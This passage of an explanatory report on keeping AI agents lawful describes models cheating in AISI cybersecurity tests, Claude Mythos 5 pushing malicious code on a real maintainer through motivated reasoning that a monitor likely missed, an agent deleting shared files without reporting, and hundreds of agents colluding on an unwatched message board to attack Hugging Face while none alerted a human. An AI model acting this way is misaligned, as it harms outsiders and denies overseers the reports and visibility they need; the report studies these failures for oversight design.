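Proof in advance is the most ambitious of these. It would probably be difficult because, as the table shows, the two kinds of agent behave differently only when breaking the law is advantageous and nobody seems to be watching. An examiner therefore has to simulate that situation convincingly, since a henchman that recognises the test will obey the law and pass.

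### Vague laws, bad laws and useful disobedience

Laws are often vague, and sometimes they conflict. Negligence law requires people to take "reasonable care", and good lawyers can disagree about what that means for a particular factory. One country may order a company to hand over records that another country forbids it to release. O'Keefe and colleagues deal with these problems partly by allowing AI agents to run some legal risk, as businesses do.

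It is difficult to decide how much legal risk an AI agent should accept. A sensible limit would depend on the harm done if the agent were wrong. It could accept a 20 percent chance that a tax deduction is invalid, because its principal can pay the money back with interest, but not a 20 percent chance that it is helping to poison somebody. The objection that laws are too vague for an agent to follow is fairly weak for the core of criminal law, since most frauds and thefts are clearly illegal. The objection gets stronger as the list of laws the agent must obey grows.

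Some laws are also unjust. The Fugitive Slave Act of 1850 obliged American citizens to help capture people who had escaped from slavery, and an agent that obeyed every law would have helped. Requiring agents to obey only a short list of laws reduces this danger. So does requiring them only to refuse to commit crimes for their principals, rather than to do whatever the state commands.

O'Keefe and colleagues also argue that in a democracy, elected legislatures give the law more legitimacy than any set of values a developer might choose. This argument is persuasive for democracies, but it doesn't apply in countries where the ruler writes the laws. A law-following agent there could serve the regime very effectively.

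A subtler objection is that societies need some disobedience. Rosa Parks broke a segregation law in 1955 by keeping her seat on a bus in Montgomery, Alabama, and the boycott and court case that followed ended segregation on the city's buses. Legislators also write many laws on the assumption that people will bend them. If every car obeyed the speed limit exactly, the limit would be stricter in practice than it is now. Foolish old laws, too, are often harmless only because nobody enforces them.

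People could still break the law themselves if their AI agents refused to help. That answer is reasonable while agents do a small share of what people do, but it becomes weaker if they come to handle most driving, publishing and paperwork, because an agent's refusal would then come close to preventing the act. This is a good reason to keep the list of laws short for agents that serve private citizens. It is a weak objection to law-following agents in government, because the leeway worth protecting is mostly citizens' freedom from the state, and officials have no comparable claim to ignore the limits on their power.

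### Why written objectives have gaps

Even a perfectly obedient agent works from instructions that somebody wrote, and those instructions will leave things out. In *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2019), Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Gillian Hadfield compared this problem to one already familiar to economists. Contracts between people are nearly always incomplete because the parties cannot foresee every situation, describing even the foreseeable ones takes time and money, and a court may be unable to verify whether some terms were met.

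In one example, a robot earns a reward for carrying boxes across a room. Someone then puts a vase in its path. The designer never thought about vases, so the reward depends only on boxes, and the robot knocks the vase over because that is the quickest route. A human worker whose contract didn't mention vases would still walk round it, knowing that breaking it would anger the employer, that colleagues would disapprove and that a court might treat reasonable care as an implied term of the job.

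Adding a penalty for broken vases fixes only that gap. Economists who study incomplete contracts have also found that strongly rewarding the easily measured part of a job can make things worse by drawing effort away from the rest. A teacher paid entirely on test scores, for example, may stop teaching anything the test leaves out. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude that AI systems will need something like a human worker's ability to fill gaps in a contract by predicting what the community would accept.

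This argument partly supports law-following AI. An instruction to obey the law implies more terms than any operator could write out, including the duty to take reasonable care of other people's property. But the law also has gaps that custom and good sense must fill. Much rude, wasteful or treacherous behaviour is legal. An agent that treated the law as a complete list of what it must avoid would be a bad employee, and probably a dangerous one in any field where legislation did not yet cover what AI agents can do.

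### Knowing a rule and keeping it

All of this assumes that an agent that understands a rule will follow it. A written ban on collusion made no reliable difference in the simulated market, which is one reason to doubt this. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, found the same problem in its cybersecurity exercises, where models cheated without being prompted to. AISI defined cheating as going outside the scope of the exercise or doing something the rules explicitly prohibited.

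All five models that the UK AI Security Institute tested cheated, and when asked about it afterwards, their answers described the cheating as wrong less than half the time, according to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (2026). Some had shown that they understood the rules. The Decoder reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol raised concerns about prohibited actions and then took them anyway.

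In a similar exercise in July 2026, AISI asked Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. AISI left internet access on and had some of the model's safety filters switched off to see everything the model could do. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took unsanctioned actions that affected outside people or organisations in nine of 43 runs. In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a stranger's software project and created fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it. AISI (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted.

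During the attack, Mythos 5 described the maintainer as a simulated character. If that was an honest mistake, better information should have stopped it. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, tested this for AISI by replaying the incident without any connection to the internet:

1. They took the summary of earlier work that the model relied on during its long task, at the point where it was about to submit the malicious code.
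2. They added up to 16 statements to this summary, suggesting or saying outright that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the exercise and that the internet was real.
3. In some copies they let the model carry on with its task for up to 50 turns. In others they asked it directly about the maintainer and the limits of the exercise.

After about four of the added facts, the model usually said that the attack would be harmful and out of scope. But with all 16 in place, it still continued the attack in all 25 runs.

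An explicit order worked much better. When Järviniemi and colleagues added a section telling the model not to attack, it attacked in only 3 of 25 runs. That is still a poor result for a plain prohibition. With so few runs, the true rate could be anywhere from about 3 to 31 percent. If it is 12 percent, an agent that faced ten such situations would have a 72 percent chance of attacking at least once.

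Six of the seven models in the main comparison, including models from OpenAI, also attacked in situations where they said that attacking would harm real people. But when the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, only three models, all Anthropic's, showed a clear gap between what they said and what they did.

Mythos 5 often gave poor arguments for thinking the maintainer was simulated. In about 90 percent of its answers, it cited the project's file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, though many human programmers keep such files. In about a third, it reasoned that the exercise had to be solvable, so the route it had found must be the intended one. In 12 percent, it treated the date, 2026, as a sign that the world was artificial, although the date was correct.

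All the clearly invalid arguments favoured carrying on, and Mythos 5 produced more of them than less capable Anthropic models. Järviniemi and colleagues call this "motivated reasoning" and suspect that training rewarded conclusions that let a model finish its task. Their evidence for that cause is indirect because they had no access to the training process.

Mistaken beliefs are a serious problem for law-following AI, because whether a law applies depends on the facts. An agent could sincerely intend never to attack a real person and still do so whenever it found a reason to think the person was not real. Courts often ask whether a person's mistaken belief was reasonable, and designers could use a similar standard. An agent would have to check its assumptions with a person before doing anything that would be a crime if those assumptions were wrong. A monitor would also need to test the agent's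 version of the facts. In a related incident, Anthropic's monitor would probably not have flagged the model's behaviour, because the model's reasoning made the attack look acceptable.

### What the other models did

To find out whether the incident was a fluke, AISI built 100 simulated cybersecurity exercises. Each gave the model a target it was allowed to attack and a summary of earlier failed attempts. AISI recorded how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider. For models that stopped, it also recorded the main reason stated in their written reasoning.

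| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason for stopping |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Harmful or out of scope |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Harmful or out of scope |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Harmful or out of scope |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Harmful or out of scope |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |
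| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Harmful or out of scope |

GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5 both have perfect scores, so an examiner who looked only at the scores would license both. But GPT-5.5 mostly stopped because it expected the attack to fail, and a more capable model with the same disposition might go through with it.

The low rates for newer Anthropic models may be good news for anyone who hopes to train agents to obey, but those models were also much more likely to suspect that they were being tested. Mythos 5 raised this possibility in only 2 percent of runs. GPT-6 Astra's result has a different weakness. In 89 percent of its runs, the model said that its tool results were fabricated, so it may have attacked because it believed, correctly, that nobody was there.

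Järviniemi and colleagues still advise evaluators to take such attacks seriously. In July, the model described the maintainer as simulated, although he was a real person.

The security company Gray Swan launched a public tracker of AI safety tests in December 2026. One test measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that had to free space in a shared file store. It deleted a large file that another team was using and finished without reporting the deletion.

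Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives cheating rates for 20 models, each averaged across 25 scenarios. The rates ranged from 0.8 percent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8 percent for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Another Google model, Gemini 4 Neon, cheated in 8.0 percent of runs, so rates can differ widely within one company. Some of the gap may reflect ability, since models may cheat more on tasks they cannot do honestly, and some may reflect how well each model recognises a test. Even so, a range this wide suggests that modern AI models are not automatically obedient, and that developers' choices probably have a large effect on whether they obey.

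An operator can therefore give every candidate model the same temptations many times before choosing one, which no employer can do with people. The choice matters because, across a million tasks as tempting as Gray Swan's, the worst model would cheat on about 628,000 and the best on about 8,000. Most real tasks are less tempting, but 8,000 is still far too many to leave unmonitored.

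## Relying on bystanders to report misconduct

Even well-behaved AI agents break some rules, and an overseer can read only some of their logs closely. A bystander may see what an inspector misses. Just as a neighbour may notice a stranger trying a back door, an AI agent working in a shared file store may notice another agent deleting a colleague's data. Relying on bystanders takes few extra resources, since they are already there for other reasons. But they help only if they report what they see, and people often fail to report misconduct.

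### What neighbourhood watch achieves

A neighbourhood watch relies on residents to call the police and on the police to respond. Holloway and colleagues combined 18 evaluations of watch schemes to check whether they reduce crime. Each evaluation compared the change in crime in an area with a scheme to the change in an area without one. Suppose burglaries fall from 100 to 80 in the watch area and from 100 to 95 in the comparison area. The watch area then has 16 percent fewer burglaries than if it had followed the comparison area's trend.

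The review's lower estimate for all the schemes together is also 16 percent, and its higher estimate is 26 percent. The lower figure comes from assuming that every scheme has the same true effect, which gives large studies most of the weight. The higher one comes from allowing the effect to vary from place to place.

Either would be a good result from some street signs and a few meetings, but the evidence is weaker than it looks from the numbers. The evaluators generally did not assign schemes to areas at random. Residents often start a watch after a run of burglaries, and burglaries tend to fall after a bad year whatever the residents do. Many schemes also included property marking and home security surveys, which may have caused some of the reduction.

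People who join a watch may report more crimes, which would bias the recorded figures against the schemes. Trevor Bennett, one of the reviewers, had earlier evaluated two London schemes and found no fall in crime. The reviewers could not explain why the schemes worked where they did.

### Neighbours who expect one another to act

People can keep an eye on their street without a neighbourhood watch scheme. In *Neighborhoods and Violent Crime* (1997), Robert Sampson, Stephen Raudenbush and Felton Earls measured this informal watchfulness across Chicago through interviews with 8,782 residents of 343 neighbourhoods. The interviewers asked how likely neighbours were to step in if, for example, children were skipping school and hanging about on a corner, or a fight broke out in front of someone's house. They also asked whether people nearby trusted and helped one another.

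The two sets of answers matched so closely that the researchers merged them into a single measure called collective efficacy, which combines trust among neighbours with a willingness to intervene for the common good. Neighbourhoods with more of it had less violence, even after the researchers allowed for poverty and earlier violence.

This is a correlation, and violence may partly explain the lack of intervention, since residents of a violent street may be too afraid to step in. Controlling for earlier violence reduces this concern but does not remove it. The finding may still help explain why watch schemes have such mixed results, because it is easier for a coordinator to put up signs than to make residents expect their neighbours to back them up.

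Trust among neighbours also has to serve the right purpose. Members of a burglary ring trust and help one another too.

### Witnesses who wait for one another

People can be less likely to act when they believe there are other witnesses, as John Darley and Bibb Latané showed in *Bystander Intervention in Emergencies* in 1968. Each student sat alone in a room and talked over an intercom with recorded voices they took for other participants, until one of the speakers seemed to have a seizure. Some students believed that only they could hear it, and others believed that one or four more people could too.

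The last column of this table shows what the results would mean for the victim if there really had been that many listeners and each had decided separately.

| Listeners, including the student | Students who reported the seizure before it ended | Chance that at least one listener reports it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85% | 85% |
| 2 | 62% | 86% |
| 5 | 31% | 84% |

Each student is more reluctant to get help when others are listening, and this almost exactly cancels out the benefit of having more listeners, so the victim is no safer with five than with one. Psychologists call this reluctance the bystander effect. Darley and Latané thought that each student felt less responsible because others could also have called for help. Indifference does not explain the effect, since many of the students who did nothing were visibly upset.

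Witnesses who can see one another may be much less likely to report a problem. In another of Latané and Darley's experiments, smoke drifted into a waiting room. Of the people waiting alone, 75 percent reported it. At that rate, at least one of three people deciding separately would report it 98 percent of the time. When three strangers waited together, somebody reported it in only 38 percent of groups. Each apparently took the others' calm as a sign that nothing was wrong.

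Evidence from real streets is more encouraging. A 2020 study by Richard Philpot and colleagues examined security camera footage of 219 public conflicts in Britain, the Netherlands and South Africa. At least one bystander intervened in about nine out of ten, and somebody was more likely to intervene when more people were present. But a street fight is easy to recognise. Misconduct in an office or on a computer network is usually harder to recognise, because it may have an innocent explanation and nobody else seems worried.

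### Employees who report their employers

The people who work at an AI company are best placed to notice misconduct there, because trade secrecy keeps most of the evidence from outsiders. *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) argues that whistleblowing is particularly effective where a company knows much more than the people overseeing it.

In November 2025, the European Commission opened a channel for such reports within its AI Office, which helps to enforce the EU's AI Act. According to *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool* (Pingen, 2026), employees, contractors, shareholders and managers can use it, anonymously if they wish, and a secure inbox lets the office ask them questions without learning who they are. The office promises to confirm receipt within seven working days, to say within fourteen whether the case falls within its powers, and to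 report on any follow-up within three months, or six in exceptional cases.

During the channel's first eight months, people who used it could not count on legal protection from retaliation, because the EU's whistleblower directive did not cover reports of AI Act breaches until 2 August 2026. Their main safeguard was confidentiality.

Protection matters a good deal, judging by what has happened to whistleblowers elsewhere. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) covers 30 people who reported wrongdoing between 1978 and 2020, in 15 industries including energy and intelligence. None of the cases concerns an AI company. The ranges below allow for cases in which the sources gave unclear information or none.

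| What Beri and Baker looked for | Share of the 30 cases |
|---|---|
| Worked for the organisation they reported | At least 90% |
| Had a moral motive, perhaps among others | At least 87% |
| Suffered retaliation | 57–67% |
| Suffered damage to their career | 43–57% |
| Feared retaliation beforehand | 43–83% |
| Doubted that anyone would act on the report | 40–83% |
| Sought anonymity | 13% |

Half of the people in the sample first reported the problem inside their organisation, but at least 83 percent had gone outside it by their final report. This suggests that internal channels often failed them, though people whose employers quietly fixed the problem would seldom have become famous enough to be included.

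Beri and Baker drew their cases at random from public lists of notable whistleblowers. They acknowledge that these lists leave out people who kept quiet and people whose reports went nowhere, and probably include too few anonymous whistleblowers, whose stories attract less attention. The study is therefore good evidence that people who report misconduct suffer for it and that some report it anyway, mostly because they think it is right. It can't show how many witnesses stay silent for each one who speaks.

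The study's recommendations include anonymous reporting channels, a ban on retaliation and cash rewards. The US Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates financial markets, already pays whistleblowers 10 to 30 percent of the penalty their information leads to. Beri and Baker propose larger rewards in AI, where a whistleblower may be giving up a very lucrative career, but always less than the full penalty. If a $1 million penalty earned a $1.2 million reward, an employee and an employer could arrange a violation, report it and share the extra $200,000.

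Reporting also depends on having enough staff to read the reports. The SEC received about 24,980 tips in its 2024 financial year and paid awards to 47 people. Critics complain that only 30 to 50 staff sift the tips, which is two or three tips per person each working day. Nearly all of those tips come from people, whose time limits how many they can write.

### AI systems that report people

AI systems sometimes report wrongdoing though nobody designed them to. In 2025 Anthropic described tests in which Claude 4 might contact the authorities if it was shown evidence of wrongdoing and told to "take initiative" in acting on its values. The programmer Theo Browne then built a benchmark, SnitchBench, to run the same kind of test on other models, as Willison notes in *t3dotgg/SnitchBench*. Such tests measure what a model does when encouraged to act boldly, so they are a poor guide to how often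 it would report anyone during ordinary office work.

Anthropic's documentation for a later model, Claude Opus 4.7, describes such reporting as "unintended behavior" that appears only when the model is inside an organisation deliberately concealing serious harm. The company advises against giving the model both powerful tools and information that a reasonable person could read as evidence of high-stakes wrongdoing.

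*AIs as Whistleblowers*, which quotes that documentation, argues that AI companies should instead train their internal AI systems to report misconduct well. As AI agents take over more of the research, employees may no longer know enough about the details to notice wrongdoing. The essay gives the example of an agent that is speeding up training software when it finds that an outside account can reach the company's unreleased models. The agent traces this access to the employee who gave it the task. An agent would normally tell its user about such a problem, but here that would warn the culprit.

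The essay includes a draft rule for such agents, with examples. In one, an agent sees that someone has removed three cases from a safety test, explaining that they were unreliable. Before reporting this, the agent should look for an approval, a record of the fault and replacement tests. If it finds them, it should let the matter drop. A sensible employee would do much the same, and an agent could probably make these checks in a minute or two.

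The essay leaves open what an agent should do if its company has no approved reporting channel, or if somebody has compromised the one it has. For now it is hard to see how a company could safely let the agent go to the police, because an agent that may report outside the company whenever it distrusts the official channel could do so because of a mistaken belief. The last section described how readily Claude Mythos 5 formed such beliefs.

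The AI researcher Jan Kulveit has suggested a more modest arrangement, in which AI assistants have a direct line to the company that developed them. He starts from the principal–agent problem in economics. In his account, the developer is a principal that rents its agent out to users and so sees little of the agent's work. A manager whose staff all worked at clients' offices would want to hear from them occasionally. A commenter on the proposal worried about how to explain the direct line without driving away paying customers.

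### Hotlines for AI agents

Euronews' *Got a rogue AI?* (September 2026) reported that, after a series of incidents, two new hotlines were letting AI agents report suspected misbehaviour by other agents. Ryan Greenblatt, a Redwood Research scientist who helped investigate the Hugging Face attack, also lists a hotline address on his online profile for AIs that want to contact him. He asks humans not to use it, and publishes encryption keys so that an AI can check that it has reached the right place.

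An agent can use a hotline only if it knows the hotline exists and can connect to it. Many of the agents that most need watching work in closed test environments, where they can't reach a web address unless the operator allows it.

Even on the open internet, websites try to keep software out. *AI Agents Are Now Emailing Me with Their Security Concerns* reproduces two emails that the security expert Bruce Schneier received from writers purporting to be autonomous AI agents. One writer had tried to open accounts on many sites, and complained that they blocked agents that admitted to being AIs just as they blocked agents that hid it.

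A hotline has the opposite problem, since its operators can't easily tell whether a message comes from an AI. One of Schneier's readers suspected that a person had written the emails as a stunt. Schneier replied that this was possible, but that both emails read like AI writing.

The people who receive reports must also decide whether to believe them. If an AI agent sent the police a convincing but false tip, detectives might investigate an innocent person. If police forces received many such tips, they might start to dismiss all messages from AI systems, including true ones. A dedicated hotline for AI agents avoids some of these problems, because its staff expect unreliable reports and a false report does not divert the police.

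### What 533 witnesses did

During the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026, AI agents saw serious misconduct that nobody had told them to report. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents on cybersecurity exercises, with each agent meant to work alone. Some exercises were impossible because the weakness the agents were supposed to exploit could not be exploited. On the evening of 8 July, one agent stuck on such an exercise found that it could leave messages where other agents would see them. About 1,200 agents eventually joined in, and some 700 took part in the attack.

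METR's investigators found that 533 agents had been on the message board for at least four hours when the attack began. Over 90 percent of them quickly joined the attack.

Many of the agents acknowledged in their reasoning that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task, and some questioned whether it was ethical. One agent recognised the activity as malicious and stayed out of it. Another kept using stolen credentials but refrained from deleting or restarting Hugging Face's machines. A third expressed the more common attitude, which the people in the smoky waiting room may have shared: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

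The agents treated one another rather well. The one that started the board passed its notes to a newcomer with the same task and more time left. Agents apologised for false alarms, thanked those who covered for them, and claimed jobs so that nobody would duplicate work. They seldom tried to benefit from the others' work without contributing. After one agent accidentally posted under another's name, they began to sign important messages so that the rest could check who had sent them.

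Some agents gave up their own chances to help the group. Several experiments could end the run of any agent that tried them, so recruiters looked for agents with little time left. One agent agreed to such a test, tried to put it off, and gave in when another agent pressed it to keep its word. A different agent volunteered, announced its test and never came back. Within about ten minutes, the others were warning against repeating the test.

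The group once restrained a member. An agent had found access to somebody's email account and was considering writing to a researcher to ask for private data. It asked the board for consent or a veto. Another agent vetoed the idea as social engineering, meaning the manipulation of a person to get access, and the first agent dropped it. Both were probably involved in the wider attack, so although the agents could hold one another to a standard, it was not the one that mattered most to Hugging Face.

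None of them told a human. A search of all the transcripts found between three and six agents that even considered it, and none of those took any step towards doing it. An AI agent that analysed these cases for METR gave three main explanations:

- The agent thought that reporting was not its job. One noticed exposed credentials, wondered about reporting them, and decided that this was not its task.
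- It saw no easy way to reach anyone. "We can notify? No user," one reasoned. None of them went looking for a way.
- It told the message board instead. One agent saw a private key in some logs and called for urgent containment, but addressed its call to the other agents.

A report could have made a great difference. The board opened more than two days before an agent first broke into Hugging Face's systems, and the attack ran until Hugging Face cut off access on 13 July. But the EU's channel would have been too slow. If an employee had used it on the evening the board opened, the seven-working-day deadline for confirming receipt would have been 17 July.

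The incident is a harsh test of AI agents as witnesses. The agents that found the board, and so could have reported the attack, were usually those with impossible tasks, which were already looking for ways to cheat. They also expected to gain from the attack. Of 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour, an AI classifier judged that 97 wanted information about how their exercise would be scored, and only 21 wanted to help their peers or the group.

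One of OpenAI's researchers pointed out that the company had also trained the agents to work with other agents in some settings, which may explain some of their loyalty. The investigators relied on an AI system to find the agents that had considered telling a human, and it may have missed some.

Most importantly, nobody had given the agents a reporting channel or told them to use one. The incident is therefore strong evidence that AI agents will not reliably report one another unprompted, but only weak evidence about whether they would do so if they had a channel and were told to use it.

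A follow-up experiment could settle much of this. About 95 percent of the agents involved ran on an internal research model that OpenAI has since deactivated, but the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available. Researchers could replay the moment when a GPT-5.6 Sol agent recognises that the attack is out of scope, giving some copies a button that alerts a human, some the button and an instruction to use it, and some neither.

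### A hundred witnesses or one

A crowd of AI agents looks like a large number of witnesses. How much the number is worth depends on whether they decide independently.

Suppose that 100 agents see an offence and each has a 2 percent chance of reporting it. If they decide independently, the chance that all of them stay silent is 0.98^100, or about 13 percent, so somebody reports the offence about 87 percent of the time. If they always make the same decision, either everyone reports it or nobody does, so the chance of a report is only 2 percent.

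| How the 100 witnesses decide | Chance of at least one report |
|---|---|
| All independently | 87% |
| As 10 groups of 10, each group deciding alike | 18% |
| As 5 groups of 20, each group deciding alike | 10% |
| All alike | 2% |

Copies of one model fall between the extremes. They differ in what they have read so far, and language models usually pick their words with some randomness, so two copies in the same position can act differently. But they share the same general tendencies. If the model is equally likely to be a type that never reports anything or a type that reports 4 percent of the time, the average is still 2 percent, but the chance of a report from 100 copies is about 49 percent. Adding more copies can never raise it above 50 percent, because there is a 50 percent chance that the model is the type that never reports.

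None of the 533 agents on OpenAI's message board told a human, which is consistent with this pattern. If each had had an independent 2 percent chance of doing so, the chance that all of them would stay silent would have been about 1 in 47,000. Either the chance of each agent telling a human was far lower than 2 percent or the agents were not independent, and quite possibly both. They shared a model and a training history, and they could read one another's messages, so an agent that might have hesitated saw hundreds of others continuing.

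Adding one witness of a different kind can raise the chance of a report more than adding any number of copies. If the 100 agents all decide alike and have a 2 percent chance of producing a report, adding one unrelated agent that reports 30 percent of the time raises that chance to 31 percent. The added agent should ideally come from another developer, have no stake in the task, and be unable to see what the others think. A different model from the same developer may not be different enough, since agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol joined the attack along with the rest.

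Shared character also has an advantage. A developer that successfully trains a model to report misconduct changes every new copy, whereas no campaign could persuade every resident of a city to call the police more often. But the copies may also share errors. If one copy mistakes something innocent for sabotage, 100 copies may do the same, and the person reading their reports could easily take them for overwhelming evidence. Reports from copies of the same model should count as little more than one report until somebody has checked the facts.

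### What reporting by AI would cost

AI agents have some advantages as witnesses. They may see far more of an organisation's work than any employee does, and they have no career that an employer could damage. They can still face retaliation, as in the simulated town, where offenders later attacked some of the agents that had reported them. The disadvantages are the harm done by false reports, the loss of users' trust, and the surveillance that reporting involves.

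Because serious misconduct is rare, mistaken reports may easily outnumber true ones, as mistaken flags do when AI systems read logs. *AIs as Whistleblowers* accepts that false reports could obscure genuine ones, and suggests acting on AI reports as little as possible until someone has measured how reliable they are. It also warns that people could plant evidence to get a colleague into trouble. An employee who found a suspicious folder might ask who put it there and why, and an AI agent would need to learn to do the same.

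Users' trust is harder to protect. People who ask an assistant about a tax mistake or a friend's drug problem may stop asking if it might report what they say. Serious criminals would leave first, because they have the most to fear and can run a freely available model that reports nothing. A public assistant that reports its users would therefore lose many of the offenders it was meant to catch, while the people who stayed would have to watch what they said.

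This objection is much weaker inside an AI company. Employees there can't pick another model, and they handle systems that could do great damage. *AIs as Whistleblowers* argues that the extra loss of privacy would be small, since AI companies already plan extensive monitoring of their staff's work. That seems right for work systems, provided the agents see only what their existing permissions allow.

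An agent that suspects its user of misconduct needs somewhere to keep notes that the user can't read, and perhaps a way to hide part of its reasoning. Both would also be very useful to an agent that wanted to deceive the company. The essay therefore proposes keeping these spaces open to the company's monitors and to the people who review the reports. Every company should require this access, because AI agents organised the Hugging Face attack in a space that their overseers were not watching.

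The essay expects AI reporting to be most useful, for now, against misconduct by people. It argues that when an AI agent misbehaves, the company can inspect and correct it directly. The attack on Hugging Face suggests that this ability isn't enough. The company could have inspected its agents at any time, but it first needed to know that something was wrong, and more than a thousand agents knew before it did anything to stop them.

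Mistaken reports about other agents also do less harm than mistaken reports about people. If an AI agent wrongly accuses another agent, somebody pauses a program and reads a log, whereas a wrongly accused person may lose a job or face the police. So it makes sense to begin with agents reporting other agents inside the companies that run them, through a channel that agents can use from within a closed test environment and where a person answers within hours.

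## Enforcing rules without a central authority

Hotlines and whistleblower channels pass reports to someone in authority. Some groups have no authority, or one too far away to help, and their members punish offenders themselves. This decentralised enforcement looks attractive for AI agents that belong to many organisations and meet on the open internet, where no single operator can discipline them all.

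### A village that guards its own pasture

Farmers in Törbel, a village in the Swiss canton of Valais, share summer pasture high in the mountains. Each farmer gains by sending up one more cow, but if they all do, the grass runs out. In 1483 the villagers signed an agreement to regulate the pasture. By 1517 they had a rule that nobody could send up more cows than he could feed through the winter.

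This rule was hard to break in secret. The villagers counted each family's cows on the way up, because the family's share of the summer's cheese depended on how many it had sent. A local official could fine anyone who sent too many, and kept half of the fine.

The political scientist Elinor Ostrom used Törbel as a case in *Governing the Commons* (1990). Many economists then thought that a shared resource needed either private owners or a government to protect it. Ostrom compared groups that had looked after pastures, forests and irrigation canals for generations with groups that had failed. The successful ones tended to share eight features, which Harré (2025), in *From Firms to Computation*, lists in this order:

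1. Everyone knows who may use the resource and where it ends.
2. The rules suit local conditions.
3. People who live under the rules can take part in changing them.
4. The people who monitor the resource answer to its users.
5. Penalties depend on how serious the offence is, and usually start small.
6. Users can settle disputes quickly and cheaply.
7. Outside authorities respect the users' right to govern themselves.
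8. In large systems, small groups run local affairs within larger ones.

Ostrom thought small first penalties suited groups whose members broke the rules only occasionally. A heavy fine for one bad week could turn a farmer against the whole arrangement.

*Beyond Markets and States* (2009), Ostrom's Nobel lecture, reports that large studies of irrigation in Nepal and forests around the world challenge the assumption that governments always manage resources better than users. It also describes experiments in which participants took less from a shared resource once they could talk, even though nobody could enforce their promises. Communication probably helps AI agents co-operate too, but the agents that attacked Hugging Face used it to plan an offence.

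The groups in Ostrom's 1990 book had between 50 and 15,000 members, many of whom expected to live beside one another for the rest of their lives. They also had something of their own to protect. AI agents may not expect to keep dealing with one another, and they may not have anything of their own to protect.

### Who pays for punishment

Törbel's official had a personal incentive to impose fines. Without such an incentive, a group can easily fail to punish an offender even when every member wants the offender punished.

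Suppose a trader gains 10 by cheating, and each of ten other traders can spend 1 to reduce that gain by 3. Three punishers reduce it by 9, which leaves the cheat 1 ahead, but a fourth brings the reduction to 12 and makes cheating unprofitable. If stopping the cheat is worth 5 to each of the ten, the group can spend 4 to gain 50.

Each trader would still rather that four others did the punishing. A trader gains by paying only when exactly three others pay as well. If four others pay, the trader can save 1 by staying out and still get the same protection. If only two others pay, the trader's money would be wasted, because three punishers are not enough. The group can therefore get stuck with nobody punishing, since no trader can improve matters by acting alone.

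The traders could punish anyone who failed to punish, but that also costs money, so they would again have to decide who pays. They could instead contribute 0.4 each and hire somebody to punish. Somebody would then have to collect the money from unwilling traders, and the group would have the beginnings of a government.

People sometimes pay to punish others even when they have nothing to gain. In *Altruistic Punishment in Humans* (2002), the economists Ernst Fehr and Simon Gächter put 240 students into groups of four. In every round, each student received 20 units of money to keep or contribute to a shared project. Each unit contributed paid 0.4 units to every member of the group. If all four students contributed everything, each ended up with 32 units, but if one kept all 20 while the others contributed everything, that student ended up with 44 and the other three with 24.

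In half of the rounds, students could then spend one unit of their own money to take three from somebody else. Fehr and Gächter reshuffled the groups so that nobody met the same person twice, which meant a punisher could never profit from an offender's later good behaviour. Even so, 84 percent of the students punished somebody at least once. Contributions rose over time when students could punish and fell when they could not. Students said that free-riders would make them angry, and anger plausibly explains why they paid to punish.

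People sometimes direct their anger at the wrong person. When Gächter and other colleagues ran similar experiments in 16 cities, participants in some cities also punished group members who had contributed generously.

An AI agent may feel nothing like anger, but its operator could instruct it to punish cheaters. The operator would then bear the cost. For example, if the agent refuses to buy from the cheapest supplier because that supplier cheated somebody else, the operator pays more. Every operator would prefer to leave the punishment to other operators' agents, so the instruction only moves the free-rider problem from the agents to their operators.

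### Law without police

Punishers also have to agree on what deserves punishment. *What is Law?* (Hadfield and Weingast, 2011) shows how a group could reach that agreement without police. Its examples include medieval Iceland, merchant guilds and Gold Rush California.

In their model, a seller deals repeatedly with two buyers, who pay in advance. Suppose each sale brings in 100 and a proper delivery costs 60, so an honest sale earns 40. By cheating one buyer, the seller saves 60. If only that buyer refuses the next sale, the seller loses 40 and comes out ahead. If both buyers refuse, the seller loses 80, and cheating does not pay. (The model also gives later profits slightly less weight, which would not change the result here.)

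The other buyer, whom the seller treated fairly, therefore has to give up a purchase because the seller cheated somebody else. She has a selfish reason to do so, because if she keeps buying, the seller and the first buyer will conclude that she no longer thinks the arrangement is worth supporting. The boycotts will then end, and the seller will be free to cheat her too.

A buyer will join a boycott if future protection from cheating is worth more to her than the purchase she gives up. Suppose she loses 20 by missing one purchase, and the protection is worth 5 in every later round. If she values each round at 90 percent of the one before it, the protection is worth 45 in total, so she joins.

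The buyers may disagree about what counts as cheating. A late delivery might be useless to one and no trouble to the other. Hadfield and Weingast therefore add an institution, such as a guild or a council of elders, that rules on disputes but cannot punish anyone. Both buyers learn from its rulings when to boycott, and the seller learns what to avoid.

The rulings must match each buyer's opinion often enough to keep her participating, though not every time. If the institution condemned only 40 percent of the conduct the second buyer objects to, its protection would be worth 18 to her, less than the 20 she gives up, so she would drop out. Hadfield and Weingast use this reasoning to explain why law tends to be public, stable and general. People need to be able to predict the rulings and to expect that the rulings will protect them as well as others.

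The model shows that such an order can exist, but not how a group would create one. It also has only two buyers, each of whom can end the boycotts by dropping out. With a thousand buyers, one buyer's absence would barely affect the seller and might go unnoticed, so each buyer would have much less reason to take part.

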